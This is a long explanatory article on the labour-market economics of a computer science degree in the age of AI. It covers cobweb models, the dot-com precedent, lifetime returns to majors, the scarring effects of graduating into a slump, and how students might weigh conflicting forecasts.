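pay: w = a − 0.5N

next class: N = 1.2w − 20

The number a stands for the strength of employers' demand. Each extra 1,000 graduates lowers pay by $500, and each extra $1,000 of pay attracts 1,200 more students. When a is 150, the market balances at 100,000 graduates earning $100,000 each. If a boom produces a class of 140,000, pay falls to $80,000.

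| Years after the slump | Graduates (thousands) | Pay ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 80 |
| 4 | 76 | 112 |
| 8 | 114.4 | 92.8 |
| 12 | 91.4 | 104.3 |

The students who enrol during the slump do best, because few others join them. Their success then attracts too many students to the next class. Each swing is 0.6 times the size of the one before (0.5 × 1.2), so pay settles towards 100. If students reacted twice as strongly to pay, the factor would be 1.2 and the swings would grow.

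Pay of 80 can also result from a permanent fall in demand. If demand has fallen to a = 118, 76,000 graduates earn 118 − 38 = 80, and that pay attracts another 76,000, so pay stays at 80. A student who sees only that pay is 80 can't tell which case applies, but pay four years later differs by $32,000 a year between the two.

If demand only partly recovers, pay falls between these two cases. The next class has 76,000 graduates however much demand recovers, so its pay will be a − 38. For someone who could earn 95 in another field to earn as much in computer science, a must reach at least 133, so nearly half of the lost demand has to return.

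In the real market, starting salaries have held up while hiring has fallen, so it makes more sense to treat w as pay multiplied by the chance of getting a job. A $100,000 salary with an 80% chance of a job then counts as $80,000. Students seem to think similarly. *Skills, Majors, and Jobs* (Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which information about the chance of finding work influenced students' choice of major much more than information about pay did.

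The delay is already visible in American computer science departments. In 2025, the 83 departments in the Computing Research Association (CRA)'s annual survey awarded a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees, up 12.8% from the year before, while the number of new majors fell by 12.9%. Job prospects can change a lot between enrollment and graduation. Damia Sargent enrolled at Neumont College of Computer Science in Utah in 2023, when, she told MarketWatch, everyone was excited. She graduated in 2026 and works as a cashier at the fast-food chain Wingstop while she looks for a job as a web developer.

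### Do students look ahead?

The economist Richard Freeman developed the cobweb model of the engineering market in the 1970s, using data on engineers with degrees. The model assumes that students judge a career by its current pay, which is somewhat doubtful because they are planning four years ahead.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, built a model in which enrolment depends on the present value of a career, meaning all the pay a student expects after graduating, with distant years counting for less. According to a National Academies summary, they tried versions in which students went by current pay, past pay, future pay or a mixture. Enrolment responded strongly to career prospects, as Freeman had found, but students seemed to base their expectations partly on the future. Enrolment should therefore swing less than the cobweb model predicts.

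Entering a field in a slump is less rewarding when other students can also predict the market. If every student in the example knew that demand was still at 150, 100,000 of them would enrol instead of 76,000, and they would earn $100,000 instead of $112,000. The extra $12,000 arises only because other students misjudge the future. Ryoo and Rosen similarly argue that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they can predict the market better than the people in it.

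Immigration dampens the cycle too. The National Academy of Engineering points out that employers can recruit engineers from abroad within about a year, so a shortage need not last until the next class graduates. The higher visa fee the Trump administration is seeking would weaken this effect and might prolong any future shortage of American graduates.

### After the dot-com crash

Computer science has been through a boom and bust before. Employment in computer-related industries rose from about three million in 1990 to over four million in 2000, then fell by 15% after internet company shares crashed, according to Weinstein's *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments*. But federal counts show that the number of bachelor's degrees in computing kept rising until 2004, when it reached about 59,000, because students who had enrolled during the boom were still finishing. By 2009 it had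 dropped to about 38,000, and it did not regain its 2004 peak until 2015.

The timing of the current cycle has so far been almost the same as in 2000–2004, when the number of graduates peaked four years after hiring began to fall. Software hiring began to fall in 2022, and the class of 2026 appears to be the largest, according to Revelio Labs' *Computer science has hit its high water mark*.

Students who chose the field despite the pessimism of 2005 faced about a third fewer competitors at graduation than the class of 2004 had. They started work around the 2008–09 recession, but the long software boom of the 2010s followed, which corresponds to a recovery of *a* in the model.

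A French study, *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers' Earnings*, found that skilled workers who started in the technology sector during the late-1990s boom earned more at first than similar workers who started elsewhere. Fifteen years later, they earned several percent less.

The dot-com crash is a single case, though, and demand did not recover for every kind of work. The number of programmers, as opposed to developers, has kept falling. The crash also left employers short of money, whereas AI now gives them another way to get beginners' work done.

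### How strongly students and universities respond

How students respond to the job market depends partly on where they study. Weinstein estimates that after the dot-com crash, computer science degrees fell by about 8% at research universities in the areas with the most computer jobs, but did not fall in areas with few. To test whether students in the hardest-hit areas reacted more because they heard more about the crash, Weinstein looked at students who had gone to university far from home. Those from San Jose and Austin, the two areas with the highest share of computer jobs, reacted much like classmates from elsewhere, so local news made little difference. The better explanation is that many students expect to work near their university and choose a subject that local employers want. Weinstein also found a nationwide effect in the version of the study published in 2022.

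Conzelmann and colleagues measured how the number of degrees responds to employer demand in nearly all subjects at four-year institutions. They combined about 153 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2017 with data on where each university's graduates live. Growing demand for chemists in Washington, D.C., for example, should matter more to a Baltimore university that sends many graduates there than to one in Oregon. They found that when demand for a major rises by 10%, the number of degrees in it rises by about 13%, and that the response grows over time.

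Universities limit how far a field can expand. The number of degrees in the most expensive subjects did not respond to demand during the study period, and selective universities responded less than others. Where degrees did increase, universities relied on temporary teaching staff and, apparently, larger classes. Students who leave computing for nursing may face the same limit, since Lichtenberg notes that nursing programmes are short of places. The shortage gives those who get in some protection against a later glut of nurses.

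When enrollment falls, universities can't easily move the permanent computer science professors they hired during the boom to other subjects, and some departments now have too many teachers, MarketWatch (2026) reports. This hurts university budgets, but the remaining students should get smaller classes and more help. In early 2024, an introductory course at the University of Michigan had nearly 1,200 students, and assistants could give each student only five minutes at a time.

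### A temporary slump or a lasting fall?

Today's slump probably has both temporary and lasting causes. Firms eventually recover from overhiring and expensive borrowing, but AI tools are still improving, so employers are unlikely to go back to giving beginners the routine coding work they had in 2021. In the model, *a* would then settle between 118 and 150. Growing demand for software could raise it, and better coding agents could lower it.

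The first real test of demand for computer science graduates will come when smaller classes graduate. At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 seniors in the class of 2027 are majoring in computer science, but only 34 juniors in the class of 2028 are. Nationally, the students who stayed away from the field in 2025 would mostly have graduated in 2029. If demand is intact, graduates' pay and job prospects should improve markedly as their numbers fall, so little improvement would mean that demand has fallen too.

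The number of graduates who find software work matters as well as the percentage, because the percentage can rise while the number falls. Suppose 60 of 100 graduates find software work one year, and 54 of 75 do four years later. The later graduates have better odds, 72% instead of 60%, but firms are hiring 10% fewer beginners.

If the slump is temporary, hiring of beginners should pick up once borrowing is easier and firms are expanding again. That has not happened so far. Software job postings have partly recovered, but mostly for senior roles, and employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI was still falling in July 2026. This early evidence makes a full recovery less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. In 2004, four years after the dot-com crash, students had also seen little sign of the boom to come.

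Employers' requirements may change before the employment figures do. During a labour shortage, firms take longer to fill junior vacancies, raise starting pay and accept people with less experience. Neumont's chief executive, Aaron Reed, told MarketWatch that falling enrolment could eventually cause such a shortage. He has an interest in that forecast because his college sells computer science degrees, and the forecast also assumes "renewed demand for technical talent". If employers still require two years' experience for junior jobs when the smaller classes graduate, that demand has not returned for beginners.

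## What does a computer science degree pay over a career?

A student who starts a degree in 2026 will probably graduate in 2030 and may work into the 2070s. Their career earnings will depend much less on the job market when they graduate than on ordinary pay in later years, unless a bad start does lasting damage. Computer science graduates have so far been paid very well in mid-career, though some would have earned a lot whatever they had studied.

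### Pay in mid-career

The New York Fed counts graduates aged 35 to 45 as mid-career. Its pay figures cover full-time workers whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree. The medians below are for 2024. Most come from Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The Highest and Lowest Paying College Majors*, which reproduces the New York Fed's data. Those for nursing and general business come from Stronghart (2026), *Which Majors Lead to the Most Stable Mid-Career Jobs?*.

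| Major | Median pay, ages 35 to 45 |
|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | $135,000 |
| Computer engineering | $131,000 |
| Computer science | $120,000 |
| Mechanical engineering | $120,000 |
| Civil engineering | $115,000 |
| Finance | $112,000 |
| General business | $90,000 |
| Nursing | $87,000 |
| Liberal arts | $75,000 |

Computer science graduates earn 60% more than liberal arts graduates and 38% more than nurses. They earn a median of $87,000 between the ages of 22 and 27, according to VnExpress' *US's computer engineering grads post second-highest unemployment rate*, so they start at about what nurses earn in mid-career. Nurses have a safer start, however, with an unemployment rate of 2.1%, compared with 7.0% for recent computer science graduates.

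These medians exclude anyone with a further degree, which makes some subjects look worse than they are. A history graduate who became a lawyer, for example, isn't counted. Computing is less affected because only 30% of people with computing degrees have an advanced degree, compared with 38% of all graduates, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Field of degree* (2025). For workers of all ages, including those with advanced degrees, the same source puts median pay in 2023 at $100,000 for computing degrees and $70,000 for all fields.

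Of these computing graduates, 47% work in computer or mathematical occupations. Software developers make up 24%, programmers 3% and managers 16%. Computing graduates have therefore earned a good part of their career pay by managing people or working in other fields.

Pay varies a great deal within each major as well as between majors. The Hamilton Project, a policy research group, estimated in 2014 that the median graduate's lifetime earnings ranged from just under $800,000 to just over $2 million depending on the major, with computer science near the top. But in every major, the bottom tenth of graduates earned less than the top tenth of people who had only finished high school.

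### What the degree itself adds

The pay gap between two majors can differ from what a student would gain by switching from one to the other. Suppose Ana would earn $110,000 with a computing degree and $90,000 with a history degree, while Ben would earn $80,000 with computing and $75,000 with history. Ana studies computing, and Ben studies history because he likes it better. Ana earns $35,000 more than Ben, but choosing computing over history raised her pay by only $20,000 and would have raised his by $5,000.

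Comparing similar students is one way to reduce this problem. *Earnings across Majors and College Quality*, a 2018 conference paper, adjusts for graduates' colleges, test scores and school grades. After this adjustment, business and engineering majors earned about 10% more than humanities majors early in their careers. But test scores don't measure everything that affects both pay and the choice of subject, such as ambition or a liking for technical work.

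Norway's admissions system provides a better comparison. Applicants rank up to fifteen combinations of subject and university, and a central office fills the places in order of school grades. Nobody knows in advance what grade a course will require, so whether an applicant lands just above or just below the cutoff is largely luck. Those just below go to a lower choice on their list. Kirkebøen, Leuven and Mogstad (2016), in *Field of Study, Earnings, and Self-Selection*, used these near misses to measure what a subject adds to earnings. Because they had each applicant's list, they also knew what that person would have studied instead.

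Applicants who studied science instead of humanities almost tripled their earnings early in their careers, but those who studied science instead of engineering or business gained little. Kirkebøen and colleagues also found that people tend to choose fields in which they have a comparative advantage, as Ana does in computing. A student who picks computing only for the money will therefore probably gain less than people who chose it because it suited them. The science category is broad, so these results don't give a figure for computer science alone.

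Raw pay gaps between majors are sometimes accurate measures of what a degree adds to earnings. In *Will Studying Economics Make You Rich?*, Bleemer and Mehta (2022) studied the economics department at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which generally turned away students whose average grade in two introductory courses was below 2.8. Students who barely met the threshold earned $22,000 a year more early in their careers than they would have with their second-choice major, a gain of 46%. This gain was very close to the raw pay gap between economics and other majors in national data, so in this case the gap seems to have come almost entirely from the degree.

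About half of the gain from majoring in economics came from working in better-paid industries, since economics majors were more likely to want and get jobs in business and finance. If a computing degree works in a similar way, much of its value depends on whether well-paying employers are hiring, so students could learn as much as earlier classes did and still gain less from the degree.

### Do technical skills lose their value with age?

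Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, argued that the advantage of technical degrees erodes as workers' skills become obsolete. A 45-year-old programmer, for example, may have spent ten years mastering tools that employers no longer use. Using online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019, Deming and Noray measured how quickly employers' skill requirements change in each occupation. In their model, the value of experience depends on how fast workers learn on the job compared with how fast their skills become obsolete, so pay should rise less with age in fast-changing careers.

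In survey data from 2009 to 2017, the earnings advantage of graduates in computer science, engineering and business appeared to be largest at the start of their careers and to decline rapidly afterward. But the survey recorded each person's earnings only once, so the 50-year-olds in it were different people from the 23-year-olds and had graduated decades earlier.

An invented example shows why that matters. In both generations, graduates in other subjects earn $50,000 at age 25 and $75,000 at age 50.

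| Computer science graduates | Pay at 25 | Pay at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 in 1990 | $60,000 (20% more than others) | $90,000 (20% more than others) |
| Aged 25 in 2015 | $70,000 (40% more than others) | Not yet known |

A survey in 2015 would find that computer science graduates earn 40% more than others at 25 but only 20% more at 50. The gap is smaller at 50 because the older graduates started with a smaller advantage, not because the advantage shrinks with age. Tracking them from 1990, when they were 25, would show that they earned 20% more throughout.

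*College Majors and Earnings Growth* (Choi, Kinsler and colleagues, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, tested this by linking the survey to payroll records from 27 states. The records run from 1985 to 2019 and cover an average of 18 years of earnings per person. In a March 2025 draft, Choi and colleagues reproduced the earlier result and then changed the method one step at a time. The table shows how computer science and engineering graduates' earnings changed between ages 23 and 50, relative to the earnings of a mixed group that includes humanities, education and health graduates.

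| Method | Relative change in earnings |
|---|---|
| One survey answer per person | −15% |
| Payroll earnings for the same year, 27 states only | −15% |
| Payroll earnings for every available year | −3% |
| Each person compared only with their own earlier earnings | +7% |
| The same, allowing for postgraduate degrees and time out of work | +2% |

The decline almost disappears once the older graduates' early earnings are included. The last figure is too close to zero to show faster growth, but it is hard to reconcile with a large loss of value. In a larger sample that separates graduates by subject, computer science graduates' earnings grew about 6% more than humanities graduates' by age 50. The gap over humanities graduates was about 8% for business and economics, 10% for engineering and 18% for medical subjects such as nursing.

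Choi and colleagues think that recent technical graduates start with a larger advantage than earlier ones did. The premium for technical degrees was about 12% higher among people born in 1988 or later than among those born by 1960. Part of the increase may reflect stronger students rather than the degree itself. Between 1992 and 2019, the share of graduates from the hundred most selective institutions who had studied engineering or computer science rose from 12.6% to 20.2%. Technical students have also moved towards computing subjects, which may have taught them more valuable skills.

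The Census paper is more convincing on earnings because it follows the same people and can show which step reverses the result. *The Returns to College Major Choice*, by Andrews, Imberman and colleagues, also followed students from Texas and found that engineering and business majors' earnings grew faster than those of liberal arts majors. But Choi and colleagues do not dispute that technical skills change quickly. Their records don't include occupations, so they can't tell whether graduates kept their pay by learning new skills or by moving into management. Someone who lost a programming job at 45 and did well as a manager would count as a success. The method also leaves out years in which a person had no recorded earnings.

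The hiring slump could create the opposite illusion, that a computing degree becomes more valuable with age. If recent graduates start with a smaller advantage than their predecessors did, a survey in the 2030s will show lower premiums among young graduates than among middle-aged ones, even if no individual's advantage has grown.

### How long a bad start lasts

Graduates in the majors most exposed to AI earned 13% less in their first year after graduation than such graduates did before ChatGPT's release. The lifetime loss depends mainly on how long this gap lasts. A 13% loss adds up to about 70% of one year's pay if it shrinks steadily to nothing over ten years, and to more than five years' pay if it persists throughout a 40-year career.

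Most of the evidence on how a weak job market at graduation affects later pay comes from recessions. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) followed Canadian men who left university between 1976 and 1995. Those who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, but the loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. They started at lower-paying firms and recovered by moving to better ones, though those with the weakest prospects recovered much less fully. Recent American graduates in majors exposed to AI have also changed jobs more often, which fits the early part of this pattern.

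*The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (Kahn, 2010) found longer-lasting wage losses. Among white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989, each additional percentage point of unemployment at graduation reduced wages by 6% to 7% at first and by 2.5% fifteen years later. The sample was small, so the Canadian estimates, which use records of far more people, are probably more reliable.

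A graduate's major also affects how much a recession hurts them. *Cashier or Consultant?* (Altonji, Kahn and Speer, 2016) examined US graduating classes from 1974 to 2011 and found that most of the effects of a large recession faded within seven years. But around the Great Recession of 2007–2009, losses were larger than past recessions would have implied, and high-paying majors gave much less protection than usual.

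A first job that doesn't require a degree seems to be harder to recover from. In the Strada and Burning Glass research, 52% of graduates started out underemployed, and 45% were underemployed ten years later. Of those who started out underemployed, 73% still were after ten years. Out of 100 graduates, that is about 38 of the original 52. The other seven underemployed after ten years must have come from the 48 who started in graduate jobs, or about 15% of them.

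The difference between 73% and 15% exaggerates the effect of the first job, because graduates with weaker skills or fewer contacts are more likely to start out underemployed and to stay underemployed. Wally Boston's *Earnings, Underemployment, and Unemployment Rates for Recent College Graduates* cites a more hopeful 2016 finding by Abel and Deitz, economists at the New York Fed, that underemployment is often temporary, although the first job can be critical.

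An experiment suggests that working in a job below their qualifications itself makes it harder for graduates to get a better one. Nunley, Pugh and colleagues (2017) sent employers fictitious applications from recent graduates. Applicants who were working in a job below their qualifications got about 30% fewer responses than those in a suitable job, while a spell of unemployment made no detectable difference. An internship during the degree offset much of the penalty. The vacancies were mostly in business, so employers hiring programmers might judge applicants differently. Still, this gives computer science graduates some reason to keep looking instead of taking the first job they can get.

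Recession studies apply only partly to a slump in one field, because employers in other fields are still hiring. But jobs outside the field tend to pay graduates less. Deming and Noray note that science majors in science-related jobs earn about 30% more than those in unrelated jobs. Graduates in the recession studies also recovered when the economy improved and better firms began to hire again. If employers permanently need fewer junior programmers, graduates can't count on a similar recovery.

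Investment banking offers a closer parallel, since its hiring depends heavily on the stock market. Oyer (2008), in *The Making of an Investment Banker*, found that Stanford business graduates who finished during a weak stock market were less likely to start on Wall Street. Most of those who started elsewhere never moved there, and they earned considerably less over their careers. The first job had lasting effects even though these graduates were highly employable and the field recovered. Entering a field while it is popular doesn't guarantee high career earnings either, as the French workers who joined the technology sector during the dot-com boom found.

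### Careers from before capable AI

All of these figures describe careers that took place largely or entirely before AI could write a working program. The mid-career graduates in the New York Fed's data mostly finished university between about 2001 and 2011. The payroll records in the Census paper end in 2019, and the recession studies cover classes that graduated in 2011 or earlier.

AI could change the pattern in either direction. If it makes skills obsolete faster than people can learn new ones, the decline that Deming and Noray expected could still appear. If it makes experienced judgment scarcer and more valuable, pay could rise more steeply with age than before, but only for graduates who get the first jobs where people develop that judgment. Today's 40-year-olds started their careers when firms still needed beginners to write routine code, so their median of $120,000 is weak evidence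 of what the class of 2030 will earn at the same age, in the late 2040s.

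## How should a student weigh these forecasts when choosing a degree?

A forecast should influence a student's choice of degree only if it changes which degree looks best. If AI takes over most office work, computer science graduates will have worse job prospects, but so will graduates in accounting and marketing. That forecast is a poor reason to switch from computer science to accounting, though it may justify considering nursing.

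### Comparing two degrees

Suppose a student is choosing between computer science and one other degree. The table shows illustrative figures for average yearly pay over a career, in thousands of dollars.

| What happens | Computer science | Another office degree | A degree for physical or care work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for programmers recovers | 110 | 80 | 80 |
| Entry to programming stays narrow | 70 | 78 | 78 |
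| AI automates most office work | 50 | 50 | 65 |

Computer science pays 30 more than the other office degree if demand recovers and 8 less if entry stays narrow. The two pay the same if AI automates most office work, so the likelihood of that case doesn't affect the choice. Computer science is the better choice if a recovery is at least 27% as likely as continued narrow entry (8 ÷ 30).

Against the care degree, the third case matters. With chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, average pay is

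computer science: 0.3 × 110 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 76

care degree: 0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × 78 + 0.3 × 65 = 74.7

Expected pay is $1,300 a year higher with the computer science degree. If the chances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, it is $3,200 a year lower. Nobody can estimate such chances to within ten percentage points, so this student should treat the two degrees as about equal in pay and decide on other grounds.

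A student can't take these chances directly from published forecasts. The AI Futures Project's 35–65%, for example, is only about what AI will be able to do. Pay for care work in the third case is also a guess, because former office workers would compete for those jobs. With the second set of chances, the care degree stays ahead only if it pays more than 57 in that case. Trying several numbers to see when the ranking changes is more useful than searching for the right forecast.

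### What the sum leaves out

Average pay doesn't account for risk. In the example, computer science pays between 50 and 110, and the care degree between 65 and 80. One way to allow for caution is to treat equal percentage changes in pay as equally important, so that halving someone's pay hurts as much as doubling it helps. With the first set of chances, computer science is then worth the same as a guaranteed salary of 72.5, and the care degree 74.4. A cautious student would therefore choose the care degree even though computer science pays slightly more on average. Debt strengthens the case for caution, since fixed repayments of 10 a year take 9% of a salary of 110 but 20% of a salary of 50.

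Some students don't finish their degree. Suppose that dropouts earn 45, and that a student has a 90% chance of completing the care degree. If their chance of completing computer science is 86%, computer science loses its lead of 1.3.

Students also often misjudge their own aptitude. Bridet and Leighton (2015), in *The Major Decision*, cite research by Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner in which students left mathematics and science after doing worse in those subjects than they had expected. A student may therefore learn more about their prospects from first-year marks in programming and mathematics than from another forecast of AI progress.

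In *Should you still major in computer science?*, Preston Cooper, who researches the financial value of degrees, recommends that students compare computer science with their actual second choice. Cooper's example is education, where early-career graduates had an unemployment rate of 1.5% but earned $45,000. Computer science graduates had a rate of 7.2% and earned a median of $90,000 in 2024. If unemployed graduates count as earning nothing, computer science graduates still earn about $83,500, compared with $44,300 for education graduates, so high unemployment is a weak financial reason to move to a much lower-paid field. Cooper also suggests that students ask how much income they would give up to study a subject they enjoy more.

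### The value of keeping options open

A student who can decide later may know more by then. In the example, a student who knew whether demand would recover would choose computer science if it would and the care degree if not. With the first set of chances, their pay would average 83.7, or 7.7 more than if they chose computer science now. A student won't know the future this clearly after two years at university, but even partial knowledge is valuable if it could change the decision.

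Bridet and Leighton estimated the value of choosing a field late, using records of Americans who graduated in science, engineering, business and economics in 1992–93. In their model, students learned as much about which field suited them from one year of varied courses as from all their education before university. People working in the field that suited them best earned about 20% more. If students had to specialise on entry, as in much of Europe, the share working outside their best field would rise from 23% to 30%, and expected lifetime earnings would fall by 1.5%, or $30,000 on earnings of $2 million.

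These estimates are preliminary and count only what students learn about themselves. Choosing later should be worth more when the job market is also changing quickly.

Bridet and Leighton estimate that changing field after graduation costs about 1.5 years' wages, equivalent to earning 30% less for five years. Malamud's *Breadth vs. Depth* (2007) found that 1980 British graduates who moved into unrelated work earned less at first but caught up after several years. Malamud's *Discovering One's Talent* found that graduates in Scotland, where students specialise relatively late, were less likely to end up in unrelated work than graduates in England. Late specialisation seems to help people find a field they want to stay in.

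A second major is another way to keep options open. In *Do Double Majors Face Less Risk?*, Hanks, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured how graduates' earnings respond when pay in their field rises or falls unexpectedly. Double majors were 56% less exposed to these shocks than similar people with one major, so a shock that cut a single major's pay by 10% would cut theirs by about 4.4%. Ohio State University, where Hanks works, reports that the reduction in exposure was 64% for two unrelated subjects and 36% for related ones.

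That result doesn't show that the second major causes the protection, because people who choose two majors may already have had broader interests and abilities. Evidence on whether double majors earn more on average is mixed. The sample also included only full-time workers aged 30 to 65, so it leaves out unemployed people and new graduates, the groups most affected by the current slump. Two majors also protect little against a shock that hits both fields. A researcher interviewed by Education Next finds that AI's abilities overlap strongly with both quantitative social science and computer science, so adding economics to computing may be a weaker hedge against AI than against an ordinary slump in technology.

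Mathematics courses take less time than a second major. Calculus, linear algebra and statistics usually count towards degrees in engineering, physics and economics as well as computing, so a student who takes them early can change subject without starting again. Internships let students test whether they like the work while they can still change course, and they partly protect graduates whose first job is below their qualifications.

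How much of this flexibility a student has depends on the university's rules. The college-advice site Educated Quest notes that liberal arts colleges keep all their majors under one administration, which may make double majors easier. Other universities put computer science in a separate school or in engineering. Where places in computer science are limited, leaving the major can be much easier than joining it later, so an undecided student may do better to start in it.

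### Before, during and after the degree

School leavers have the most freedom to choose a degree but the least information to base the choice on. At a university that lets them choose a major after a year, they can take programming, mathematics and one serious alternative before deciding. If they must choose a subject when they apply, they should give more weight to their aptitude, because a mistake will be harder to correct.

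A student halfway through a degree should ignore the fees and effort already spent, since switching won't recover them, and consider how much longer a switch would take. Under the second set of chances, the care degree pays more on average. Someone who stays in computer science and works for 40 years earns an average total of $2.80 million. If switching to the care degree adds one year of study, with fees of $20,000, the total is 39 × $73,200 − $20,000, or about $2.83 million. If it adds two years, with the same fees each year, the total falls to about $2.74 million. The care degree would therefore have been the better choice at the start, but a student who needs two extra years to switch would earn more by staying in computer science. Moving from computing to statistics might add no time.

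Students who stay in computer science are still likely to work in computing if they find a job. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that the share of young computer science graduates in computer and mathematical occupations fell by less than one percentage point between the pre-pandemic average and 2023–24. Their data end before coding agents became common.

Recent graduates have already paid for their degree and often have to decide whether to take a master's. Projected starting salaries for 2026 were about $12,700 higher with a master's degree than with a bachelor's. If the course takes a year and costs $30,000, a graduate who turns down an average starting salary to take it needs almost nine years to recover the cost, while one who would otherwise have been unemployed all year needs less than two and a half. Both estimates are optimistic, because some of the pay gap probably exists because master's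 graduates would have been stronger applicants anyway.

Computing Education Things' *Is a Computing Degree Still Valuable?* gives the advice of Sajjaad, whose own master's consisted largely of projects. Sajjaad thinks a master's can suit people who lacked direction as undergraduates, but warns against using one to delay a job search and recommends creating a start-up or a serious project instead. The worst outcome of that route is a year without income and still no offer, though Sajjaad says it is that someone hires you. A small project with real users is therefore a safer way to demonstrate the same skills.

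### Advisers who disagree

Prominent people give students conflicting advice, partly because they expect different futures. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, expects more people to take up programming as it gets easier. In *Learn the Language of Software*, he calls the advice not to learn coding among the worst career advice ever given. He points out that in the 1960s, just as keyboards were making programming easier, the economist Herbert Simon predicted that the occupation would become extinct.

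Ng also argues that people get better results from AI if they know a field's vocabulary. A collaborator who had studied art history could describe style and palette to an image generator, and got much better images than Ng did. This is a good argument for learning some programming, but many of the people Ng has in mind are scientists, marketers and recruiters, who don't need a computer science degree. Ng's company sells programming courses, and the letter advertises one.

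In *Do programmers have a future in the age of AI?* (2026), Reuven Lerner, who sells programming courses, expects the world to need more programmers, though he acknowledges that companies are laying them off. An Irish Times advice column for students, *Given AI, should students avoid studying computer science?* (2026), similarly argues that "vibe coding", in which people describe a program and let AI write it, doesn't produce code that is safe and ready for customers. That is a reason to employ people to check the code, but those people may not be beginners.

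Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, recommends computer science because people with deep technical knowledge will use AI tools "10 times more effectively", according to TNW's *DeepMind’s Hassabis says a STEM degree makes you 10x better with AI*. He didn't give a measurement to support the number. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that mid-level programming "is not going to be a career for much longer" but that the degree would remain useful for quite a long time. Patrika (2026) reports that Hinton compared coding to Latin, which is worth learning even for people who never speak it. That comparison may not reassure a student who needs to earn enough to repay a loan.

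Some AI company leaders recommend moving away from software. In February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested work that involves people or the physical world, and named semiconductors as one promising industry. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, has said that if he were a student today, he would probably choose physical sciences over software. According to a transcript in The Singju Post, Amodei expects AI to take over coding first and the rest of software engineering later. Until then, he argued, people could gain a lot from the part they still do, because someone who does the remaining 5% of a task when AI does 95% becomes 20 times as productive. That holds only if AI's share needs almost no checking.

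Anthropic's co-founders Jack Clark and Daniela Amodei, who both studied literature, make a case for the humanities. *The billionaire Anthropic cofounder who majored in literature* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Clark advises against "rote programming" and favours degrees that combine ideas from many subjects. Clark also said that philosophy now offers great job prospects, since Anthropic employs several philosophers. But several jobs at one company don't show wide demand for philosophers, and he and Amodei are far from typical literature graduates. In mid-career, liberal arts graduates have earned much less than computer science graduates.

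Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, warns against leaving computing for comparative literature out of fear of AI, because AI is "probably even better" at that, according to Entrepreneur's *This Co-Founder of a $380 Billion AI Company Studied Literature in College*. His point, as in the example with two office degrees, is that a threat to both fields is no reason to switch. The economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives a reason to take this point seriously. *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) defends his earlier remark that if he ran the council today, he would reluctantly choose current AI systems over 20 staff economists. He worries about the people who learn by doing that kind of work, so economics may have the same problem with training beginners as programming.

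Universities have interests too. Fortune (2026) reports that Christina Paxson, the president of Brown University, told a panel that year that nobody knows what students will need in 10 to 30 years. She thought that communication and critical thought were probably more important than learning to code in Java. Brown is known for liberal education, but her advice is more credible because she admits the uncertainty. By contrast, Duke University's *Computer Science* (2026) promotes the university's own major as one that still opens doors in every direction. Applerouth's *College ROI & Majors in the Age of AI* (2025) warns of a surplus of computer science graduates and advises families to weigh personal fit and practical experience as heavily as pay. Applerouth runs a tutoring firm, which can profit whatever subject students choose.

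Most of these forecasters would probably agree that a student should learn enough to judge AI's output. They disagree about whether employers will pay beginners to do that work, and running companies or universities gives them little special knowledge of the answer.

### What employers want from juniors

Employers increasingly want junior hires who can supervise AI from the start. Jack Zemke, the Tulane graduate at an AI start-up, told Hollingsworth and Forster that employers expect recruits to "operate on the frontier" immediately. Nicholas Mattei of Tulane called employers' expectations "kind of crazy".

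A junior developer needs to know how software works internally to check AI's code. Adventures in Nodeland, written by a software engineer, lists algorithms, networking, databases and distributed systems (programs that run across many computers) among the subjects needed to judge what AI produces. It also argues that bootcamps, which teach programming in a few months, are closing as a route into the profession, because their graduates relied on junior jobs to learn the rest. If that is right, a full degree has become more useful relative to a short course, even though degree graduates also find it harder to get work.

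Employers outside software want some of the same things. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, advises young people to work on critical thinking, writing and performing well in meetings, and promises "plenty of jobs" to those who do, according to Fortune (2026). That is much too strong, since many unemployed graduates can write well. But a programmer who has to find out what a forestry company wants from AI will need those skills as well as technical ones.

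### How departments are changing their courses

Many of the new courses are for students in other subjects. Peter Stone, the head of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, developed an introduction to AI for students outside the department, ABC News reports. Purdue University has made AI part of its graduation requirements, and Ohio State requires AI fluency, which students acquire partly in practical workshops. Northwestern University is adding an AI major and reducing the machine learning prerequisites for students in other subjects. Its computer science department wants to hire three more professors to meet demand from these students, even though fewer new students are choosing its own major.

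These courses make it easier to combine computing with another field, which could help students who want to keep their options open. They may also increase competition for computer science graduates, because an employer who wants someone to use AI in marketing can now hire a marketing graduate who has studied AI.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these changes help graduates find work. Georgia Tech's training before internships is closer to what employers ask for, but the plan to expand it is not evidence that it works. Students who get such internships may have been strong applicants anyway. A fair test would offer places by lottery when too many students apply, then compare the jobs that students who won and lost the lottery hold a year after graduation. The syllabi that Frank and colleagues studied are too old to settle the question.

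There is slightly more evidence on how students should use AI while learning. Dario Amodei said Anthropic's studies found that some ways of using AI weaken people's coding skills and others don't. Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, argues that people develop critical thinking by doing hard things. A department that lets AI agents complete every assignment may therefore produce graduates who are used to AI but can't tell when its code is wrong. Before choosing a department, a student could ask how often it makes students write, test and explain a program without AI, and what share of its latest graduates found software jobs.
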